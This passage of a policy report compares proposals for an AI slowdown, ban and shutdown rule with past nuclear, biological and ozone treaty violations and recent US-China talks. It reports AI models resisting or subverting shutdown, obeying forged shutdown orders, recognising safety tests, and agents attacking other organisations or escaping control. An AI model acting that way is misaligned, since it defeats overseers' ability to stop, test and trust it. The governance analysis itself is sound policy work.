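Finke's plan is closer to a supervised slowdown than a halt, since members could raise the limit in steps. He points out that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit as training data and methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, while better methods add a further threefold gain. Together, these are equivalent to using 12 to 15 times as much compute each year. If governments froze the compute limit but did not restrict research, only the threefold gain would remain. Measured by how long each tenfold gain takes, progress would continue at a little over 40% of its previous speed.

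Many people in the industry would prefer a slowdown. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that countries could agree on one. A slowdown would preserve more of AI's benefits than a ban and wouldn't require governments to police ideas. Safety researchers could study each new generation of models and perhaps use it to solve problems they couldn't solve alone.

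Scher and colleagues think relying on AI to do alignment research would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not solve the problem and more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. They accept that even a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be long enough.

The choice depends largely on how much warning governments expect. In a slowdown, officials have to judge before each step whether the next models will be safe, using tests that a model may recognise as tests. They can stop when they see dangerous behaviour if it appears gradually, but a slower pace only delays the disaster if it appears suddenly.

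A slowdown might be easier to enforce than a halt because a company with a legal way to make progress has less reason to hide its work. A company that cheats successfully also gains more under a halt, since its competitors have stopped. But a slowdown leaves more experts and published methods available to a secret project.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Casar is a Texas Democrat. The announcement called the bill "forthcoming", but the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it that day.

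The sponsors argue that AI companies promised to stop if they couldn't develop their technology safely, then did little to keep that promise. They overlook OpenAI's two-week halt in August, but such a short halt hardly refutes their argument.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The table compares the bill with MIRI's draft.

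| | MIRI's draft agreement | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent or open-ended ban | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Developing or deploying superintelligence |
| Temporary measure | None | A pause in advanced AI development |
| Who enforces it | The United States and China, with a technical body | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Punishment | National penalties for people and companies; sanctions or force against states | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
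| How restrictions end | The council agrees to relax them | The pause ends once the agency has rules and a review process; the ban stays |

The first part of the bill's definition covers much more than most people mean by superintelligence, because a system only has to match human performance. The summary doesn't specify whether that means the performance of an average person or an expert. If it means an average person, prosecutors could argue that some current models already qualify. A developer can't reliably know in advance whether a new model will meet either part of the definition, yet its staff could face prison if it did. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is much easier to tell whether someone is building a nuclear weapon than whether a new model will meet the definition.

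The pause would work better for prevention, since it would stop developers before anyone had to judge a finished model. The summary doesn't define "advanced" development. If Congress used the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the pause would start at ten times the limit in MIRI's draft.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who opposed regulation could end the pause early by having the agency adopt weak rules quickly, while one who wanted a longer pause could delay the rules.

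The bill is one of the few proposals that deal directly with shutdown resistance, but its sponsors have described that part in two ways. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes the announcement, in which the ban covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities.

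A strict ban could outlaw all seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested if "subverting" included quietly carrying on with a task. If the agency instead supervised repairs, developers could keep their models but would have to show that they no longer resisted shutdown. So the agency would need the kind of tests that models may learn to recognise.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. President Trump opposes restrictions on AI. Like Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

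### If other countries carried on

Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. In their summary, the American ban doesn't depend on other countries agreeing. If none agreed, the law would bind developers in the United States while Chinese developers continued.

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier, and superintelligence could take much longer. Chinese developers would also be unable to train on the answers of newer American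 models, and American export controls could limit their supply of chips.

If the US halted development, Chinese developers might become more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team without close rivals has less reason to skimp on safety. But Chinese companies also compete with one another, and their government may want to use the halt to take the lead. Americans would then depend on safety decisions made in China, where US law has no force.

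The sponsors could reply that the United States can hardly ask others to stop while its own companies lead the race. A domestic ban would show that Washington was serious, which in an assurance game might persuade a government that was willing to stop if others did. It would not restrain a government that wanted to win, and the summary includes no inspectors or chip register to help Washington tell the two apart.

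## What nuclear, biological and ozone treaties show about cheating

Governments have restricted dangerous products before, even when some states and companies still wanted to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Almost every country has joined all three, but someone has secretly broken each one. The way others discovered and responded to these violations is some of the best evidence on whether a near-universal AI rule could withstand cheating.

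### Iraq's undeclared sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. By late 1999 the agency had agreements with 139 states, and carried out just over 2,200 inspections that year.

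These checks tested whether a state's declaration was correct but assumed that it was complete (IAEA, 1999). An AI registry would have the same weakness if officials inspected only the data centres that companies had listed.

Iraq exploited that assumption. It had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. But *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere, Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, which turns natural uranium into material for a bomb.

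Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. When the inspectors arrived in May, they found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. But at a site called Tarmiya, they noticed that the buildings had needed a huge supply of electricity, which didn't fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there.

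Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. The United States had abandoned this method decades earlier, and some people called it obsolete. Thorne, who led one of the inspections, concluded that inspectors should not rule out a method just because it is uneconomical. Inspectors looking for a secret AI project could make the same mistake if they searched only for the newest chips in one large building.

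Even with the Security Council's backing, the inspectors struggled to see the magnets. Guards kept them out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. They arrived at the next camp unannounced. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. A few days later, Iraq admitted to its enrichment work and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

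The inspectors went on to destroy the equipment, but they could do so only because Iraq had just lost a war. The affair also left lasting suspicion, because a state that has cheated once may find it very hard to prove that it has stopped. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming that it was again hiding weapons programmes, and found none.

Regular inspections didn't deter Iraq from misusing even the material it had declared. An IAEA document describes a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel by April 1991, which bombing stopped that January. The agency judged that this would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation". A government may not care about being caught if it expects to have a weapon before anyone can respond, and an AI developer close to a decisive lead might reason the same way.

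### Stronger inspections and North Korea's exit

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples in more places. These samples can reveal nuclear work because it leaves tiny particles behind. Inspectors can now look for undeclared activity as well as check what the state has declared.

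But the protocol binds only states that agree to it. By December 1999, more than eight years after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency's board had approved 46 protocols, of which eight were in force. AI inspectors could lose years in the same way if they needed a new agreement with each country every time they found a gap in their powers.

North Korea exposed a different weakness, because inspectors found a discrepancy early but the response failed. In 1992, IAEA inspectors had trouble verifying the country's first report on its nuclear material, and their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Finke recounts that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and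 the Security Council has imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has its weapons.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. South Africa also built them in secret before it joined. It made seven devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and told the world in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. This is encouraging evidence that a state can give up a dangerous technology, though hiding a copy of a trained AI model would be much easier than hiding a bomb.

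### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It allows work on the same germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what it intends to do. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

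The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The Soviet Union secretly gained a type of weapon that the United States, its main rival, had publicly given up in 1969.

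The programme left few traces that outsiders could interpret, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The clearest sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments couldn't prove otherwise.

Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia agreed to mutual visits but never opened its main military laboratories, and the United States was still accusing it of violations in 2025.

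This history shows the risk of relying too heavily on whistleblowers. If each of 20,000 employees had independently had a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government, about 200 would have done so every year, but 14 years passed before a senior scientist defected. The state watched its employees closely and punished disloyalty, and many of them thought the work was legitimate. Ken Alibek, another of the programme's leaders, said after defecting that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The lack of inspections therefore made cheating easier and also helped the people involved justify it.

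Governments later drafted an agreement to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose commercial and military secrets. AI companies and governments could raise both objections to data centre inspections.

### CFC-11 in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has a better record. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and set a 2010 deadline for ending their production worldwide. The protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had more time to comply and, from 1991, could get money from a Multilateral Fund to convert their factories. China and India joined after richer countries agreed to create the fund.

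CFCs also leave evidence that no government can hide, because the gases mix into the atmosphere and stay there for decades, where scientists in other countries can measure them. Old foam keeps leaking CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, but without new production the amount in the atmosphere should fall steadily. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that after 2012 it was falling only about half as fast as before.

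Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or about 25%. Air circulation had also changed, so the true increase might have been as little as half of that. But the gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a source in the north. In Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so they concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

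Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped narrow the search. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Scientists couldn't locate the rest, partly because many regions have no suitable stations nearby.

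The cheats probably gained a cheap ingredient for making foam. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by campaigners and journalists that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, although the air measurements couldn't show which industry was responsible. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the findings but promised a monitoring network and higher penalties. The authorities also closed some illegal factories.

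Emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) measured a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, which was close to the level before the violation. Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the episode had been "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and that the treaty "appears to have passed".

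The protocol passed that test, though no one fully explained what had happened. Chinese inspectors found much less illegal production than the measurements implied. The 2021 study estimated that foam made with the illegal gas held an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of it, which will leak out for years. Even so, if production has stopped for good, the violation should add less than 2.5% to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere.

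### How an AI violation would compare

The table compares these violations with a training run that breaks an international limit on computing power, such as the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| | Iraq's nuclear programme | Soviet biological programme | CFC-11 | Forbidden AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule forbade | Making nuclear weapons | Making biological weapons | Producing CFCs after 2010 | Training above a set amount of compute |
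| What trace it left | Electricity use, large equipment, uranium | An accident and defectors | Gas that other countries could measure | Chips and electricity for a large run, little for a small one |
| What the cheat gained | Military power | A secret weapon | Cheaper production | Profit and perhaps military power |
| What happened on discovery | Inspectors destroyed the equipment after a war | Private protests, then an admission | The government enforced the ban | Unknown, and possibly too late to matter |

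A large AI training run, like the enrichment plant at Tarmiya, uses far more electricity than an ordinary building. But a secret run releases nothing that drifts across the border for another country to measure, so inspectors depend on chip records, site visits and informants.

Model weights are more like bacteria than uranium. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model from one stolen file. Destroying the original sample or file does little once copies exist.

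A rule against shutdown resistance would also be hard to verify, for much the same reason as the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors can detect anthrax bacteria without knowing whether a laboratory intends to use them in a weapon. Similarly, they could find a powerful model on a company's computers without knowing whether it would resist being shut down. A limit on training compute is more like the limits on CFCs, because checking it doesn't require judging the model's behaviour.

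The gains from cheating would probably be much larger than they were for CFCs. Foam makers could use other chemicals, and the Multilateral Fund could pay for new equipment. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put the CFC market at around $10 billion when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and Nvidia's stock market value at $4 trillion. Comparing a whole market with one company's stock market value exaggerates the difference, but it is still very large.

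It also matters whether a company or its government is cheating. The illegal CFC-11 seems to have come from companies evading a government that had reasons to stop them, so publishing the evidence was enough to get it to act. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, the government itself cheated. If a Chinese or American company secretly broke an AI agreement that its government wanted to keep, the CFC case would be the better guide. If the government ran the project, other countries could expect the denials and delays that inspectors met in Iraq.

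The last big difference is time. CFC-11 emissions had been rising for more than five years before anyone published evidence of it. In that time, a developer could complete nearly twenty 100-day training runs, one after another. Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. A few extra years of emissions did limited damage that enforcement could stop from growing, but if a forbidden AI system escaped human control, finding the company that built it might not help.

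### Scholars who use the comparison and those who reject it

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. She reports that critics of the comparison object that AI has many everyday uses, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and people disagree about the risk in a way that they didn't after the bombing of Hiroshima. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas models spread easily once somebody releases their weights. It therefore suggests that traditional treaties may be too slow.

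Supporters of the nuclear comparison usually focus on chips. According to Hatz, Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that checking an AI agreement could become no harder than the checks already achieved under nuclear treaties, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. Other researchers Hatz reviews accept that chips are like uranium in some respects, but point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. They also find no direct nuclear parallel to the release of model weights.

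Most experience with inspections comes from the nuclear field. Baker's study counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification, but only two major ones elsewhere in post-war arms control, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports, and concludes that verification is essential. It warns that agreements between two countries can collapse when relations worsen. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia has since expired, after Russia suspended its participation.

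Hatz argues that a historical case can be useful even when it differs from AI, because it can reveal what would fail. Her examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. Other countries might react the same way to an AI treaty run by the United States and China.

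Scher, who helped write such a treaty, uses all three precedents mainly to show that governments have done similar things before, not that doing them again would be easy. He also notes a difference that favours an AI agreement. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its builder along with everyone else. But a leader who thinks that risk is small will see an AI system as an advantage, much as Iraq's leaders saw nuclear weapons.

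### Fewer violations or none

All three treaties seem to have reduced what they banned, but the size of the effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same decades without them. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only about nine have them today. American alliances and the cost of a bomb probably also discouraged some countries from building one.

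The evidence is clearest for CFC-11, because scientists can estimate total emissions whether or not anyone reports them. Emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and were below a fifth of that even during the violation. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the Biological Weapons Convention, so a secret programme with no accidents or defectors might never be discovered.

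None of the treaties prevented every violation, and how much that matters depends on the harm. A rule that cuts CFC emissions by four-fifths prevents most of the damage. But if a single forbidden AI system could cause an irreversible disaster, a rule that stopped four developers out of five might only postpone it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without a treaty there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds such a system, and that a treaty cuts this to 2%. The treaty then lowers the chance that it happens at least once from 41% to 10% over five years, and from 88% to 33% over twenty. With figures like these, a treaty that sometimes fails could still be well worth having, especially if safety researchers could solve the problem within a few years. Governments that expected to need decades would want much better enforcement than any of these three treaties has had.

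## Whether the United States and China would accept a common rule

An AI agreement with better enforcement than those treaties would need to include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit training runs, admit inspectors or make developers prove that they could shut their models down.

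### From Washington to Shenzhen

President Xi Jinping of China visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. Trump didn't expect the visit to produce any restrictions. He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

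The two governments then published nearly identical promises. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. China's list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't limited to systems that exceed human ability.

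Both texts also promise a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. An agent that ignored an order to stop but harmed nobody might not qualify as such an incident.

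The channel could still help. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped and attacked American hospitals. Beijing could tell Washington that it hadn't ordered the attack, identify the company and make the company revoke the agents' credentials. But a government can share only what it knows, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious plan on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even if they did, each country could still choose its own tests and decide what counted as a pass.

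Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention shared tests, inspections or limits on development.

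The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Washington hasn't explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander could have to confirm every strike, or could approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to the machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

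Human approval is also different from the ability to shut a system down. An officer could approve an attack by a swarm of drones and then be unable to call it off.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". This was a real change from September, but it set no rules for developers.

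The next commitments with deadlines involved only the United States. On 3 December the White House met the six companies that had signed its AI accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that their trade truce lasts only until 10 January, so a tariff dispute could soon disrupt the AI talks too.

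### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump sees AI as a contest that one side will win. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said after Shenzhen. Bessent argues that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim does not fit 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models broke into other organisations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepts dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

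China gives different reasons. After Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he called for open and inclusive development because AI affects everyone's well-being. Beijing also sees AI as a source of economic growth and global power, and Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

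Beijing has some reason to be suspicious. Amodei paired his proposed slowdown with strict controls on chip exports to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage.

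A shutdown requirement might be easier for the United States and China to accept than a slowdown, because it could apply equally to both and let their developers keep training and competing. However, models that accept shutdown may perform worse, and inspectors may learn secrets.

China has its own version of the principle. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government expert committee issued in 2021, give people the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time and call for AI to remain under human control. This is close to a shutdown rule, but the norms are guidance rather than law. An updated safety framework from China's internet regulator stresses the need to watch for technology that people can no longer control, according to Mint. The filing system for public AI services is stricter, but it focuses mainly on training data and forbidden content.

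Chinese leaders also have political reasons to want obedient AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that unchecked misuse of AI could threaten political security and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* (2026). But the leadership treats regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters and is reluctant to accept outside limits on development.

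### Six routes to a shutdown rule

Governments could make shutdown a global requirement without first agreeing to ban superintelligence. The table compares six ways of doing so.

| Route | Who must act first | What compliance would look like | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal pledge with shared tests | Washington and Beijing | Developers pass common tests and drills, and the governments exchange results | Developers in other countries, and unreleased models if testing happens only before release |
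| Market access | A large market, such as the EU | Developers demonstrate shutdown before selling a model there | Developers that sell nothing there, including state laboratories |
| Chips and cloud services | The United States and allies that supply chipmaking equipment | Customers keep a working switch as a condition of buying or renting chips | Users of Chinese, older or smuggled chips |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies and large companies | An auditor certifies the system | Anyone who can do business without a certificate |
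| UN, G20 or "red lines" agreement | A group of willing governments | Members pass national laws and report on enforcement | Developers in non-party states |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states | A state avoids projects that a rival would attack | Projects that rivals can't find or don't fear |

A reciprocal pledge is closest to what the two governments already discuss. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent by agreeing that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a pledge on shutdown, each government could require its largest developers to run the same tests, using the same kind of verified shutdown order, and then send the failure rates to the other government. Biyani and colleagues have run one such test on American and Chinese models.

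The United States and China could each test only the models they knew about, and checking the other's results would be easier for the United States. American officials can download Kimi K3 and repeat a Chinese test on it, but Chinese officials would need a company's cooperation to repeat a test on the weights of a closed American model.

The military understanding shows that a vague pledge may change little. In September the US defence chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A pledge to stop every copy of a system within, say, 20 minutes would be harder to meet in name only, because observers could time a drill.

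The EU could enforce a rule through access to its market without waiting for the United States or China, since it can already keep a model from being sold there. A developer would comply if its European business was worth more than the cost. One that earned $2 billion a year in Europe would probably stay if compliance cost $500 million, but would probably leave if complying also lost it $3 billion of business elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits helped bring countries into that treaty, but customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border more easily than they can stop a download. China has also warned against using safety fears to justify unilateral trade barriers, so it might regard an EU rule as protectionism.

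The United States has more leverage over chips, though it now aims it at Chinese companies. A shutdown condition on chip sales would have to bind American customers too, and might have to offer Chinese buyers something, such as the "older chips" that Trump is willing to sell. Otherwise Beijing would see the condition as another attempt to hold China back. American leverage may weaken as China builds its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it does so, though he thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

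Technical standards need the least diplomacy. Machine makers already have an international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850. A standard for AI could specify who may order a shutdown, how the system verifies the order, how quickly every copy must stop and how an auditor checks for copies still running. Engineers from both countries could write it while their leaders argued about chips. The internal standards due from American companies in January could provide a first draft, but the White House has emphasised controls on models entering other systems, not shutdown. A standard is also voluntary until a law, customer or insurer requires it, so a developer whose model had failed the test could choose not to apply for a certificate.

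An agreement among many countries would have more legitimacy than one written by two rivals. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable bans by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included a ban on AI that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese consent, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. An official familiar with the plan suggested something like a coalition of the willing. Without the two leading countries, such a coalition would not cover most frontier developers, but its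 members could set shared conditions for selling AI in their markets.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on fear of sabotage rather than agreement to restrain states. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seems likely to give that rival control over everyone else. The state might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

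This threat might deter an obvious bid for dominance, but it is a poor way to enforce a rule that AI must accept shutdown. A spy satellite can't show whether a model obeys an order to stop, so a rival would have to judge a project by its size or by stolen information. If a careful laboratory looked as threatening as a reckless one, it would gain no protection from being careful. Developers would also have a reason to hide their work or split it between sites. Sabotage works best against a large data centre before training ends, because finished weights can be copied elsewhere.

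The threat of sabotage also has to be very strong to deter a leader who expects a decisive gain. If winning is worth 100 times what the project costs, and the leader ignores every other danger, the project is still worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 99% chance of stopping it. Fear of retaliation or war would lower the chance needed, but it would also make the rival more hesitant to attack. A government could also mistake an attack by runaway agents for deliberate sabotage, so two countries that relied on this kind of deterrence would need the incident channel even more.

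### Is self-interest enough?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any state that understood superintelligence would want to join a ban and help enforce it, because its leaders don't want to die. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons, but it hasn't started a nuclear war. The page concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might take the risk, but it calls those odds far too optimistic. If such a leader remained unconvinced, other countries could threaten force.

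A milder version of this argument holds for a state's own systems, since surely no state wants to own an AI it can't stop. But a state also wants weapons that its enemies can't stop, and a general might worry that a rival could trigger a shutdown switch with a forged order. Some models in Biyani and colleagues' tests obeyed forged orders. Self-interest therefore gives each state reason to keep a switch and to prevent its rival from examining it.

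Whether self-interest also restrains a state depends on what its leader believes. Suppose its rival has stopped building, and the leader thinks a new model has a 20% chance of resisting shutdown and causing a disaster ten times as bad as winning is good. Building is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 9%, so the leader should stop.

Suppose the model passes a test that never fails a safe model. If the leader thinks the test catches 80% of dangerous models, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 5%, and building looks worthwhile. If he thinks models recognise the test so often that it catches only 20%, his estimate is still about 17%, and he should stop. Trusting a weak test too much can therefore be as dangerous as not fearing the disaster. But even with the weaker test, he should build if he expects going first to bring a decisive advantage that makes winning three times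 as valuable, because the limit on acceptable risk then rises to about 23%.

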